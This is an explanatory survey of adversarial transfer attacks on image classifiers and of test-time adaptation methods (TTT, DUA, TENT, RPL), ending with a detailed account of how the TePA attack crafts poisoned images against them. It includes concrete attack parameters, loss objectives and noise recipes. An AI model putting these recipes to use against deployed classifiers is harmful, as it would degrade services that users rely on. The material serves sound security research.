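In effect, the attacker raises the average loss over many transformed versions of the image. Xie and colleagues draw one random transformation at each step, so the averaging happens over the course of the attack. Momentum contributes to this averaging because its running sum contains gradients from several differently transformed copies. They also tried rotating and flipping the images, but attacks that used resizing and padding transferred best.

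They tested the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 15/255 and *p* = 0.5. The table gives the results for images made using Inception-ResNet-v2 (IncRes-v2). The last column gives results for a version of Inception-v3 whose training set included images altered to fool other networks (ensemble adversarial training).

| Attack | IncRes-v2 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
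|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.6% | 19.3% | 8.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 97.9% | 17.7% | 4.6% |
| With input diversification | 95.8% | 40.5% | 8.2% |
| With momentum | 98.4% | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| With both | 96.1% | 67.4% | 25.1% |

Against Inception-v4, diversification alone raises the success rate of iterative FGSM by 22.8 percentage points, momentum alone raises it by 28.2, and the two together raise it by 49.7, almost the sum of the separate gains. This fits the view of Xie and colleagues that the two methods reduce overfitting in different ways. Against the adversarially trained network, the combined gain is larger than the sum, but three quarters of the attacks still fail.

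These percentages are hard to compare across papers. Dong and colleagues had reported 62.1% for momentum alone on the same pair of networks, while Xie and colleagues reported 45.9%. Dong and colleagues' budget was only slightly larger, at 16/255, but they took ten steps where Xie and colleagues took about 18 smaller ones, and the two groups used different photographs.

Raising the probability *p* lowers the attack's success on the surrogate and raises it on unseen models. At *p* = 0 the attack overfits as before. At *p* = 1 the surrogate receives only transformed images, and the attack transfers best. The tradeoff was clearest with ensembles. Xie and colleagues used momentum to attack six networks at once and tested the images on the held-out Inception-v3. Adding diversification lowered the success rate on the six surrogates from 96.9% to 90.1% and raised it on the held-out network from 71.4%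 to 80.7%. Even a small *p* brought much of the gain in transfer, with little loss of success on the surrogates. Extra steps also no longer reduced transfer. With *p* = 0.5 and no momentum, the success rate on unseen models kept rising as the number of steps went from 15 to 31.

Xie and colleagues also attacked six models from the 2017 competition and report an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the winning method. This average is misleading as a measure of transfer because three of the six models were among the surrogates. The other three were the best defences in the competition, and the average success rate against them was 51.4% with both methods and 35.7% with momentum alone. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 69.8%, was against a defence that also resizes and pads its inputs at random. The combined attack succeeded only 20.0% of the time against the winning defence,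 which uses a denoising network to remove perturbations.

### Shifting the image

Translation-invariant attacks apply the same idea to small shifts. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that ordinary networks base their predictions on similar regions of an image, while defended ones rely on other regions. They therefore raised the average loss over copies of the image shifted by a few pixels in each direction. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow. Because convolutional networks respond almost identically to slightly shifted images, the attack can instead compute one gradient, shift it in every direction and average the results, giving large shifts less weight. This amounts to blurring the gradient before taking its sign. Adding the blur to an attack with random resizing and four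 ordinary surrogates raised the average success rate against eight defences from 62% to 82%. It made almost no difference against JPEG compression, where the attack already succeeded 82.5% of the time. The methods combine easily, and He, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A New Ensemble Method for Concessively Targeted Multi-model Attack*, used momentum, random resizing and blurring in every step.

### When resizing hurts

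Random resizing became a standard part of transfer attacks, and most later methods add further transformations to it. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) show that random resizing can backfire. The single-network tests of 2018 used only ordinary networks as surrogates and used adversarially trained ones only as targets. Jiang and Chen used adversarially trained surrogates, each trained on images altered by a many-step attack against the network itself. This is a stronger form of training than the ensemble kind.

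The attack stayed fixed at ten steps with momentum and a budget of 16/255, and only the surrogate and the probability *p* changed. This version of the transformation shrinks the image to as little as 90% of its width and pads it back to the original size. The main comparison uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two ResNet-50 surrogates, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The four targets have other architectures, and three (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B) are more recent than any network in the 2018 tests. The table compares *p* = 0 with *p* = 1.

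| Target | Ordinary surrogate, no resizing | Ordinary surrogate, resizing | Adversarially trained surrogate, no resizing | Adversarially trained surrogate, resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

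Against every target, resizing helped the ordinary surrogate and hurt the adversarially trained one. The percentages include photographs that the target would have misclassified anyway, so they overstate how often the attack caused the error. The pattern is the same on images that the targets normally classify correctly. There, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 increased the ordinary surrogate's success rate from 31.2% to 45.3% and then 49.2%, and reduced the adversarially trained one's from 70.5% to 65.9% and then 58.2%. The effect is named after scissors because one curve rises as the other falls.

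Two surrogates can differ in more than one respect, so Jiang and Chen also compared six versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the size of the changes they had trained on. Against Swin-B, resizing raised the ordinary version's success rate from 41.2% to 54.2%. The version trained on changes of 0.5/255 reached 88.4% without resizing but 82.9% with it. Resizing lowered the success rate most, by 12.5 points, for the version trained at 2/255. Against ViT-B/16, the point at which resizing became harmful was less clear, and it clearly lowered the success rate only for versions trained at 2/255 or above.

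The effect also appeared when they added resizing to ten published attacks and tested the images on Swin-B. The success rate fell for all ten attacks with the adversarially trained surrogate and rose for nine with the ordinary one. These counts overstate the strength of the evidence, because many differences were under two points and the attacks share images, surrogates and much of their design. Jiang and Chen estimate that the ten attacks provide about as much evidence as four or five independent tests.

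### Noise and distortion in the gradient

To explain this, they added random noise of at most 1/255 to each pixel and measured how much the surrogate's gradient changed. The cosine similarity between the gradients before and after was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's gradient therefore contains a lot of noise, some of which can be cancelled by averaging gradients over transformed images, while the adversarially trained network's gradient has little noise to cancel.

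Resizing also blurs fine detail, which pushes the gradient away from its original direction however many copies the attacker averages. Jiang and Chen measured this displacement and the variance of the gradient averaged over 20 transformed copies. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the variance was 0.057 times that of a single untransformed gradient. For the adversarially trained one, it was 1.38 times as large, which means the random transformations added more noise than the averaging removed. The displacement was nearly the same for both surrogates, at 0.93 and 0.92 times the gradient's length, although only the ordinary one benefited from lower variance.

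If blurring causes most of the damage, shifting the image should do less harm than resizing it. Jiang and Chen tested this by separating the effects of resizing and shifting. Across several adversarially trained surrogates, resizing lowered the success rate by 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3. With ordinary surrogates, both helped: resizing added 4.4 points and shifting added 8.5. The gradient blurring used in translation-invariant attacks caused a larger drop of 18.4 points with an adversarially trained surrogate.

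This experiment also addresses the objection that the main comparison shrinks images, whereas Xie and colleagues enlarged them. The separated test enlarged images by up to 10%, as in 2018, and adversarially trained surrogates then lost 14.2 points under the full transformation, compared with 9.1 when images were shrunk.

One surrogate, the ResNet-50 trained on changes of 8/255, does not fit the explanation. Its gradient is noisy, and averaging reduced the variance to 0.027 times the original, so resizing should have helped. Instead, the success rate fell by 6.6 points. Jiang and Chen present the explanation only as a candidate, and their variance measurements average 20 copies at once, while the attack uses one per step. The finding that resizing hurts these surrogates does not depend on the explanation.

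### Choosing a surrogate

On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a better surrogate than the ordinary network. Its success rate with resizing was 65.7%, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary network, and its lead was larger without resizing. The lead depends on the strength of the adversarial training, however. In the comparison of six versions, the one trained on changes of 8/255 had a success rate of only 44.4% without resizing, close to the ordinary network's 41.2%.

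The advice does not apply to small images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and no resizing, two adversarially trained surrogates reached only 29.1% and 24.9% against ordinary targets, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 83.9%. Resizing also mattered less on small images. At *p* = 0.5, it lowered the results of the two adversarially trained surrogates by about four points each and raised those of ordinary surrogates by two to four. On CIFAR-100, its effect ranged from −0.1 to +1.5 points across seven surrogates. Most of the poisoning experiments use images of this size, so the choice of surrogate probably matters more in them than whether the attacker resizes.

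Researchers who use transfer attacks to test a defence face the same uncertainty. If they attack with an adversarially trained surrogate and leave resizing on by default, the attack is weaker than it could have been and the defence looks better than it is. Jiang and Chen did not test ensembles that mix both kinds of surrogate. The 2018 ensembles included networks with ensemble adversarial training, and resizing still improved transfer.

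Jiang and Chen propose turning resizing off when the average cosine similarity of the surrogate's gradients under small noise exceeds 0.92. They fixed this threshold in advance, and it correctly predicted whether resizing would help or hurt on seven new ImageNet surrogates. On CIFAR-100, where resizing had little effect, it was right for three of seven. Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, it was right 21 times, as often as the simpler rule of turning resizing off whenever the surrogate is adversarially trained. An attacker who trained the surrogate can apply the simpler rule without measuring anything.

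## Classifiers that keep learning from their inputs, 2019 to 2022

A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly in fog. Before attacking anything, Cong and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 93.0% of clean test images, 64.8% of images with the most severe fog, and 19.2% of images with the most severe loss of contrast. Researchers call a mismatch between the training images and later ones distribution shift. Weather, lighting or an ageing sensor can cause it.

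One remedy is to train on foggy images too, but then the developers have to foresee every condition the classifier will meet. Training on one kind of shift, such as Gaussian noise, often does not help with another, as *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) notes. Retraining later may not be possible either. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, give the example of a hospital system whose developers do not know which scanner it will be used with, and rules on sharing images may prevent them from collecting data from many hospitals. The operator does have the trained model and a stream of new, unlabeled images, and test-time adaptation uses both.

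The gains can be large. After ten batches of 200 foggy images, two methods called TENT and RPL had each raised the ResNet-18's accuracy in fog above 80%. After 40 batches, Cong and colleagues measured:

| | Clean | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 93.0% | 58.1% | 64.8% | 19.2% |
| TENT | 92.1% | 68.3% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| RPL | 91.8% | 64.9% | 84.0% | 83.6% |

Adapting lowered accuracy by about one point on clean images and raised it by 7 to 65 points on corrupted ones. The conditions were favourable, since the adaptation images had the same corruption as the evaluation images and none were poisoned. Still, an operator who freezes the model to protect it from poisoning gives up gains of this kind.

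### TTT: predicting how an image was rotated

A classifier can adapt without labelled data by learning a task that generates its own labels. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) used rotation prediction in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their method, test-time training (TTT), rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has the network predict the angle. The correct angle serves as the label, and it is available because the program applied the rotation itself.

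The network's shared lower layers, called the feature extractor, turn the image into a list of features. One branch then predicts the class, and the other predicts which of four angles the image was rotated by. During training, the developers minimise the sum of the two branches' cross-entropies. After deployment, the network can still compute the rotation branch's cross-entropy on every image that arrives. TTT uses this as its adaptation loss and updates the feature extractor to lower it. The unchanged classification branch then predicts the class from the new features.

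Learning to recognise rotations improves classification only if the two tasks need similar features. For a simplified model, Sun and colleagues showed that TTT helps when the gradients of the two tasks' losses are correlated. Their results on video frames are consistent with this. Compared with the same network without adaptation, online TTT raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% and on dogs from 15.5% to 22.4%, but left accuracy on airplanes at 70.2%. They point out that rotation is less informative for airplanes, which may appear at many angles.

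The standard version of TTT takes ten gradient steps on each image, makes its prediction and discards the update. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the update for later images. On the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the online version's error averaged 20.4%. It did better on 13 of the 15 corruptions than a method trained in advance on all the test images without their labels. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was still rising after 50,000 corrupted images.

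Cong and colleagues attack the online version. Their Y-shaped ResNet-18 was 71.4% accurate on foggy images when frozen and 81.9% accurate after adapting to 1,000 of them. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the two branches separate only after the fourth group of residual blocks, so a rotation update can change nearly every convolutional layer.

### What batch normalisation stores

The other three methods change only the batch normalisation (BN) layers, which contain less than 1% of a typical network's parameters. The output of a convolutional layer consists of channels, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. For every channel, a BN layer computes

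$$\text{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where μ is the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β by gradient descent, like its other weights. It gets μ and σ simply by measuring. During training, a BN layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch and also keeps running averages of them. A conventional classifier then uses the stored averages for every image it receives after deployment.

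Stored statistics can distort a layer's output when the images change. Suppose that a channel's activations had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and that fog lowers these to 2 and 0.5. With statistics measured in fog, the layer would normalize an activation of 3 to (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2, a strong response. With the stored statistics, it computes (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 and passes on a weak one.

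This may explain why the frozen ResNet-18 did so badly at low contrast, where the Y-shaped version, also frozen, reached 83.6%. Cong and colleagues credit the Y-shaped design, but the Y-shaped networks also replace BN with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately and stores none that could go out of date. The experiment changed the design and the normalisation together, so it cannot separate their effects.

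### DUA: replacing the statistics gradually

Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA) updates the stored mean and variance and leaves everything else alone. Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, designed it for cases such as a car driving into fog, where images arrive singly and the system cannot wait for a large batch. For each image, DUA makes 64 randomly flipped, cropped and rotated copies, measures each channel's mean over the copies, and mixes it into the stored mean:

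$$\hat\mu_k = (1 - w_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1} + w_k\,\mu_k, \qquad w_k = 0.1 \times 0.94^k + 0.005$$

The variance follows the same rule. DUA computes no gradients and has no adaptation loss. (Mirza and colleagues call the decaying part of the weight "momentum", but it is unrelated to the gradient momentum of transfer attacks.)

The weight starts from 0.1, decays by a factor of 0.94 with each image, and never falls below the floor of 0.005. The first image therefore gets a weight of 0.099, the second 0.093 and the tenth 0.059. To find how much of the training statistics survives, multiply what each image leaves in place:

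$$0.901 \times 0.907 \times 0.912 \times \dots \times 0.941 \approx 0.447$$

Ten images replace about 55% of the stored statistics. Later images get smaller weights, but fewer images come after them to dilute their share, so each image ends up with between 4.9% and 5.9%.

Mirza and colleagues reported DUA's average error on the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions after different numbers of images. Setting those errors beside the share replaced shows how quickly the benefit arrives:

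| Images seen | Training statistics replaced | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 37% | 36.4% |
| 25 | 75% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 88% | 27.2% |

By the hundredth image, the weight has almost reached the floor, and the statistics change slowly from then on. At a constant weight of 0.005, ten images replace only 4.9% of the stored statistics, 139 images replace half, and 500 images replace about 92%. The same ten images therefore have about eleven times as much influence on a newly deployed model as on one that has run for a while. The slow rate also limits recovery, because if the statistics are already distorted when the weight reaches the floor, removing most of the distortion takes hundreds of ordinary images.

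Mirza and colleagues also alternated clear and foggy scenes for an object detector. The detector recovered quickly each time the weather changed back, which they attributed to the learned weights never changing. Ten foggy images raised the accuracy of Cong and colleagues' ResNet-18 from 64.8% to 76.5%. TENT and RPL exceeded 80% after ten steps, but each step used 200 images, so the comparison does not show that they learn more from each image.

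### TENT: lowering entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) went further in *Tent*. Their method, TENT, discards the stored statistics and normalises each batch with its own mean and variance. It also updates γ and β by gradient descent on an adaptation loss, the Shannon entropy of the predictions averaged over the batch.

For the earlier photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is −0.28, 0.14 and 0.14. A descent step therefore raises the score for "cat" and lowers the other two. A step of size 1 would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.75 and reduce the entropy from 0.83 to 0.70. The step would be the same even if the photograph showed a ship. TENT can adjust the logits only through γ and β, which all the images in the batch share. Wang and colleagues rely on this sharing to avoid a useless solution,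 since a model that adapted freely to one image could always reach zero entropy by giving its leading class all the probability.

The case for using entropy is that it tends to rise with error. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and stronger corruption raised both entropy and loss. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, changes in entropy during adaptation correlated with changes in loss, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

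Most of TENT's benefit on small images comes from using each batch's own statistics. On the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions, this reduced the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and updating γ and β as well reduced it to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding errors were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. On ImageNet-C, TENT's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% with new statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained on adversarial noise. That network did better than TENT only on noise, the kind of corruption it had trained on.

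TENT can also increase a classifier's error rate. A classifier trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers before adaptation and 79.8% after it. A model that is wrong about most images probably has little to gain from becoming more confident. TENT also brought no improvement on two test sets made by repeating the original collection procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the shift is natural and harder to describe.

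Wang and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as another kind of shift, and suggest that adaptation at test time might help counter them. They do not consider that an attacker could exploit the adaptation itself.

### RPL: learning from the model's own labels

Another way to learn without labels is to treat the model's own prediction as the label, which researchers call a pseudo-label. Many pseudo-labels are wrong when the images have shifted, and ordinary cross-entropy gives large gradients to labels that the model finds unlikely. Rusak and colleagues therefore proposed robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), which updates γ and β like TENT but uses generalised cross-entropy as its adaptation loss:

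$$L_{\text{RPL}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the pseudo-label, usually the class the model currently ranks highest, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0 and equals $1 - p$ when $q = 1$.

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. Cong and colleagues use $q = 0.8$, so a prediction made with a probability of 0.9 has 92% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, while one made with a probability of 0.3 has only 38%. Uncertain predictions, which are more often wrong, therefore change the model less. The loss also cannot exceed $1/q$, or 1.25, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

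RPL's advantage over entropy minimisation depends on the dataset. Rusak and colleagues found that RPL was better by about one percentage point on ImageNet-sized tasks, while entropy minimisation did better on small images. For instance, a network trained on heavily augmented CIFAR-10 images had an error of 8.5% with entropy minimisation and 9.0% with RPL. In tests by Cong and colleagues, TENT, which minimises entropy, also beat RPL on all four CIFAR-10 test sets.

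RPL also needs a model that starts out reasonably accurate. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen so that an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0% on them, which means every pseudo-label is wrong at the start. Adapting the model to them with RPL raised its accuracy to 0.13%, about the same as guessing.

### Two routes from one image to another

An uploaded image can affect the prediction for someone else's image, either through the statistics of a shared batch or through a lasting change to the model.

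In the foggy channel, activations have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so an activation of 3 is normalized to 2, a strong response. If 20 of the 200 images in the batch come from one user, and their activations average 7 with the same standard deviation, the batch mean rises to 2.5 and its standard deviation to 1.58. The other users' activation of 3 is then normalized to only 0.32. In this invented and extreme example, a tenth of the images nearly erases a strong signal in the rest, mostly by inflating the variance. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) observe in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* that changing some of the inputs in a batch inevitably changes the statistics used for the others. The effect is immediate and ends with the batch, because the layer measures new statistics for the next one.

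A lasting change to the model affects whoever sends images later, even if they never share a batch with the user who caused it. In TENT, the effect normally starts with the next batch, because the method predicts before it updates γ and β. If a service updates first, as Nguyen and Nguyen assume, the change also affects the current batch.

The table gives both routes for each method, using the online version of TTT. It shows TENT and RPL as Cong and colleagues run them, with batch normalisation.

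| Method | What it updates | Adaptation loss | Shared batch statistics | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Feature extractor | Cross-entropy on rotation | No | Yes |
| DUA | Stored BN mean and variance | None | No | Yes, fading as images arrive |
| TENT | BN scale and shift | Entropy | Yes | Yes |
| RPL | BN scale and shift | Generalised cross-entropy | Yes | Yes |

TTT avoids the first route because it processes images one at a time and uses group normalisation. The standard version also avoids the second because it discards every update, but this prevents it from accumulating what it learns from a stream. DUA forms each batch from copies of a single image, so users never share a batch. It makes lasting changes to measured statistics, not learned weights, and new images gradually overwrite those changes. The weights that TTT, TENT and RPL change are not automatically overwritten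 in this way. Later images may move them back towards useful values, but only if the gradients happen to point in that direction.

Su and colleagues point out that the attack of Wu, Jia and colleagues leaves out the gradient update when it computes the poisoned images. It may therefore exploit the shared statistics of one batch more than the adaptation process. Cong and colleagues tested whether poisoning has a lasting effect on the model. They fed it poisoned images first and then measured its accuracy on separate, unpoisoned images. TTT, TENT and RPL adapted to those evaluation images before predicting, and the researchers then reset the model to its earlier state. No poisoned image shared a batch with an evaluation image, so any damage had to come from changes that remained in the model after poisoning.

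### Methods that filter, average or restore

A model that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, and by 2022 researchers were adding safeguards against this. They designed these safeguards for ordinary difficult images, but some of the techniques were later used to protect against poisoning.

EATA, introduced by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, adapts a classifier to only some of the images it receives. Niu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to different portions of a noisy ImageNet test set and found that images with low-entropy predictions helped most, while those with very high-entropy predictions could reduce accuracy. EATA therefore skips images whose prediction entropy exceeds a threshold. It also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the average of those it has already used. Finally, it penalises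 changes to the parameters that matter most for ordinary images, because Niu and colleagues found that models adapted to corrupted images lost accuracy on uncorrupted ones.

SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also skips high-entropy images. It looks for parameters at which entropy stays low even if the parameters change slightly, and it restores the original parameters when average entropy falls so low that the model has probably collapsed. A collapsed model may assign nearly every image to the same class with high confidence. According to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), skipping high-entropy images and searching for stable parameters together keep the gradients in a normal range throughout adaptation.

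CoTTA (2022) takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly moving average of the model's past weights and, when confidence is low, averages predictions over altered copies of the image. It also resets a small, random fraction of the weights to their original values at each step. ROID (2023) reduces the influence of uncertain or repetitive predictions and mixes a small share of the original weights back into the model after each update.

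## How the 2023 attack makes its poisoned images

Cong and colleagues released the test-time poisoning attack (TePA) as a preprint in August 2023 and published the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. TTT, TENT and RPL each change the model to lower an adaptation loss on whatever images arrive. In TePA, the attacker alters images so that this loss is high, then lets the target model adapt to them. The attacker makes the images differently for each adaptation method. DUA has no adaptation loss, so the attacker just adds random noise.

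### The attacker's position

The attacker knows which adaptation method the target model uses and can collect images similar to its training data, but knows nothing about the target's architecture, training settings, weights or outputs. They cannot choose when their images arrive, so the target may already have adapted to any number of other people's images. None of the methods for making the poisoned images requires feedback from the target, so the attacker can prepare them all in advance.

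Su and colleagues later classified this attack as grey-box. In their usage, a grey-box attacker knows the target's initial weights, so the label overstates what this attacker knows. They also call the attack offline, meaning that all the poisoned images arrive before normal adaptation starts. This is true of the main experiments, but Cong and colleagues also tested poisoned images that arrived among clean ones or after them.

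The attacker needs to know which adaptation method the classifier uses, because the method determines how the attacker alters the images. Cong and colleagues do not test an attacker who guesses the method wrong, but confusing TENT with RPL would make no difference, since the attacker uses the same images against both.

The conference's reviewers were instead concerned that the attack requires several users to update one shared model. They considered this plausible in some settings, such as cars that share a road-sign classifier, but thought it might limit where the attack applies. If each phone adapted its own copy of a model, for example, an attacker could only poison the copy on their own phone.

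### Surrogates trained on other images

Cong and colleagues train their surrogates on the 70,000 ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10's training set. The targets are ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so no surrogate shares a training image with its target.

Against TENT and RPL, the surrogate is a VGG-11, an older design without the shortcut connections between layers that define a ResNet. The researchers also trained it with different public code. An attack that works under these conditions cannot depend on the two networks sharing an architecture or training procedure.

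The test against TTT is less strict. The surrogate has to predict rotations as well as classes, so it is a ResNet-18 that splits into two branches after the third group of residual blocks. The CIFAR-10 targets split after the fourth group, but the CIFAR-100 targets split after the third, so the ResNet-18 target for CIFAR-100 has almost the same architecture as the surrogate, apart from the number of classes. Papernot and colleagues had found in 2016 that images transferred best between networks with the same architecture, so this experiment does not show much about an attacker who has to guess the target's architecture.

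A surrogate with ten classes can still attack a target with 100. Ordinary cross-entropy would be awkward here because the two networks do not have the same labels. But entropy does not depend on a label, and the four rotation angles are the same for every dataset. The surrogate is less informative in this case, however. An image that makes it hesitate between a cat and a dog may not make the target hesitate between any of its 100 classes. (One passage in the preprint gives CIFAR-10 as the surrogate's training data for these tests, which contradicts the paper's own description of the setup. The final version omits it.)

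### From seed image to poisoned image

PoiGen, the procedure for altering images, starts from a clean seed image. Cong and colleagues give no rule for choosing seed images and do not say where theirs came from. The attacker does not need to know what a seed image shows, because none of the recipes requires a class label. The choice of seed might still affect the results, because an image that the surrogate already classifies with low confidence needs less alteration to reach high entropy.

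For TENT and RPL, PoiGen then applies the 2018 combination of gradient momentum and input diversification, with entropy in place of cross-entropy. It takes 200 steps of 1/255, resizes and pads the image with probability 0.5, uses a decay factor of 1 and limits the total change to 32/255. Cong and colleagues note that the attacker could substitute any newer transfer attack. They don't report results without momentum or without resizing, so one cannot tell from their experiments how much either contributes. Later tests by Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing matters little on images of this size.

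A pixel can reach its limit in 32 steps, which leaves 168 for corrections. But because the decay factor is 1, old gradients keep their full weight in the running sum. If a pixel's gradient has pointed upwards with the same strength for 100 steps, cancelling the sum takes another 100 steps of equal strength in the opposite direction. Late corrections therefore mainly affect pixels whose gradients have been weak or inconsistent.

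The paper's pseudocode adds each step to the clean seed image instead of the current image, which appears to be a slip. If the attack worked this way, no pixel would change by more than one step (1/255), and the budget of 32/255 would have no effect. Cong and colleagues report that larger budgets do more damage, so the steps presumably accumulate, as they do in other iterative attacks.

### Rotation loss for TTT

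Against TTT, the attacker looks for a change to the image that makes the surrogate's rotation branch predict the wrong angle. The poisoned image should also produce a high rotation loss in the target, which then updates its feature extractor to reduce that loss.

The labels in this update are still correct, but the altered image misleads the model. Suppose the alteration makes the rotation branch classify an upright dog as turned by 180 degrees. The target then has to adjust its features until it classifies the altered picture as upright, and this can weaken features it needs for ordinary dogs. Cong and colleagues add that earlier research found a strong correlation between a network's accuracy on rotations and its accuracy on classes. This makes the attack plausible, but it does not guarantee that damaging one accuracy will damage the other.

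A change computed only for the upright image might stop working once the target rotates it. PoiGen therefore computes a change for the upright image, rotates the result by 90 degrees, computes a further change, and continues through all four angles. It goes through the angles three times because a change made for one angle can undo part of an earlier one. Cong and colleagues took the idea from universal adversarial perturbations, which use one change to fool a network on many different images, and applied it to four rotations of the same image.

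Each angle gets 20 steps per pass, for a total of 240. The first ten steps move each pixel by 4/255, the next five by 2/255 and the last five by 1/255. A pixel can therefore reach the limit of 32/255 in eight steps, and the smaller steps refine the result. The description does not make clear whether the limit applies to each of these changes separately or to their total.

Cong and colleagues measured the rotation loss on a ResNet-18 target trained on CIFAR-10. Losses clustered near 0 for clean images but were around 1.5 for poisoned ones, which showed that the surrogate's errors had transferred to the target. On the poisoned images, the target did slightly worse than a network that gave all four angles equal probability, which would have a loss of 1.39.

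### Entropy for TENT and RPL

TENT lowers the entropy of its predictions, so the attacker raises it:

$$\max_{\delta} \; H\big(f_s(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f_s$ is the surrogate, $x$ is the seed image and $\delta$ is the change made to it. A poisoned image should make the target assign similar probabilities to different classes. When TENT then adjusts the target to make its predictions more confident, the image provides little signal favouring the correct class.

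RPL's loss is $(1 - p^{0.8})/0.8$, where $p$ is the top probability. Cong and colleagues reuse the TENT images because higher entropy usually means a lower top probability, and therefore a higher RPL loss. Take a target with ten classes that gives its top class 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine, at 0.011 each. The entropy is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 9 \times 0.011 \ln 0.011 \approx 0.095 + 0.450 = 0.54$$

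and the RPL loss is 0.10. If the attack reduces the top probability to 0.1, all ten classes are equal. The entropy rises to ln 10, or 2.30, which is the maximum for ten classes, and the RPL loss rises to 1.05.

Between these extremes, the two losses can move in opposite directions. A target that divides its probability equally between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 and an RPL loss of 0.53. If it gives one class 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, its entropy rises to 1.55 but its RPL loss falls to 0.42. An attacker who cared only about RPL could maximise the RPL loss directly. Reusing the images is simpler, and it protects an attacker who mistakes one method for the other.

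### Random noise for DUA

Since DUA updates only stored statistics, the attacker just adds Gaussian noise to the seed image:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.8)$$

The second number is the variance, so *n* has a standard deviation of 0.89. The noise averages zero, but it still affects the statistics by raising the variance of many filters' outputs. These filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, which are small in a smooth region such as sky, and the noise makes them large everywhere.

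Suppose one such channel has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 0.01, and that the noise adds 0.04 to the variance. Since ten images replace about 55% of a newly deployed model's statistics, the stored variance after ten noisy images is

$$0.447 \times 0.01 + 0.553 \times 0.05 \approx 0.032$$

The standard deviation has risen from 0.1 to 0.18, so the layer now normalises an activation of 0.2 on a clean image to 1.1, instead of 2.0 as it did before the attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why the attack can work with noise that has no particular pattern.

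The attack uses random noise and no surrogate model, so it doesn't involve transfer. Its success against DUA is therefore evidence that DUA is fragile, but doesn't show how well surrogates work. Images with random noise also probably do less damage than images designed to distort the statistics.

The noise can also exceed the perturbation budget, ε, as it is usually defined, which is a limit on the change to each pixel value. At the default ε of 32/255, the change has a standard deviation of about 29 on the 255-step scale, and roughly a quarter of the pixel values would change by more than 32. The same budget therefore means different things for DUA and for the other three methods.

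| Adaptation method | Surrogate | Attack loss | Gradient steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Two-branch ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy on rotation, over four angles | 240 |
| TENT | VGG-11 | Entropy | 200 |
| RPL | VGG-11 | Entropy, same images as for TENT | 200 |
| DUA | None | None; random noise | 0 |

### Submitting the images

In the main experiments, Cong and colleagues sent up to 100 poisoned images to TTT and DUA. They sent up to 40 batches of 200 poisoned images (8,000 in total) to TENT and RPL. Sending that many images increases the risk of detection.

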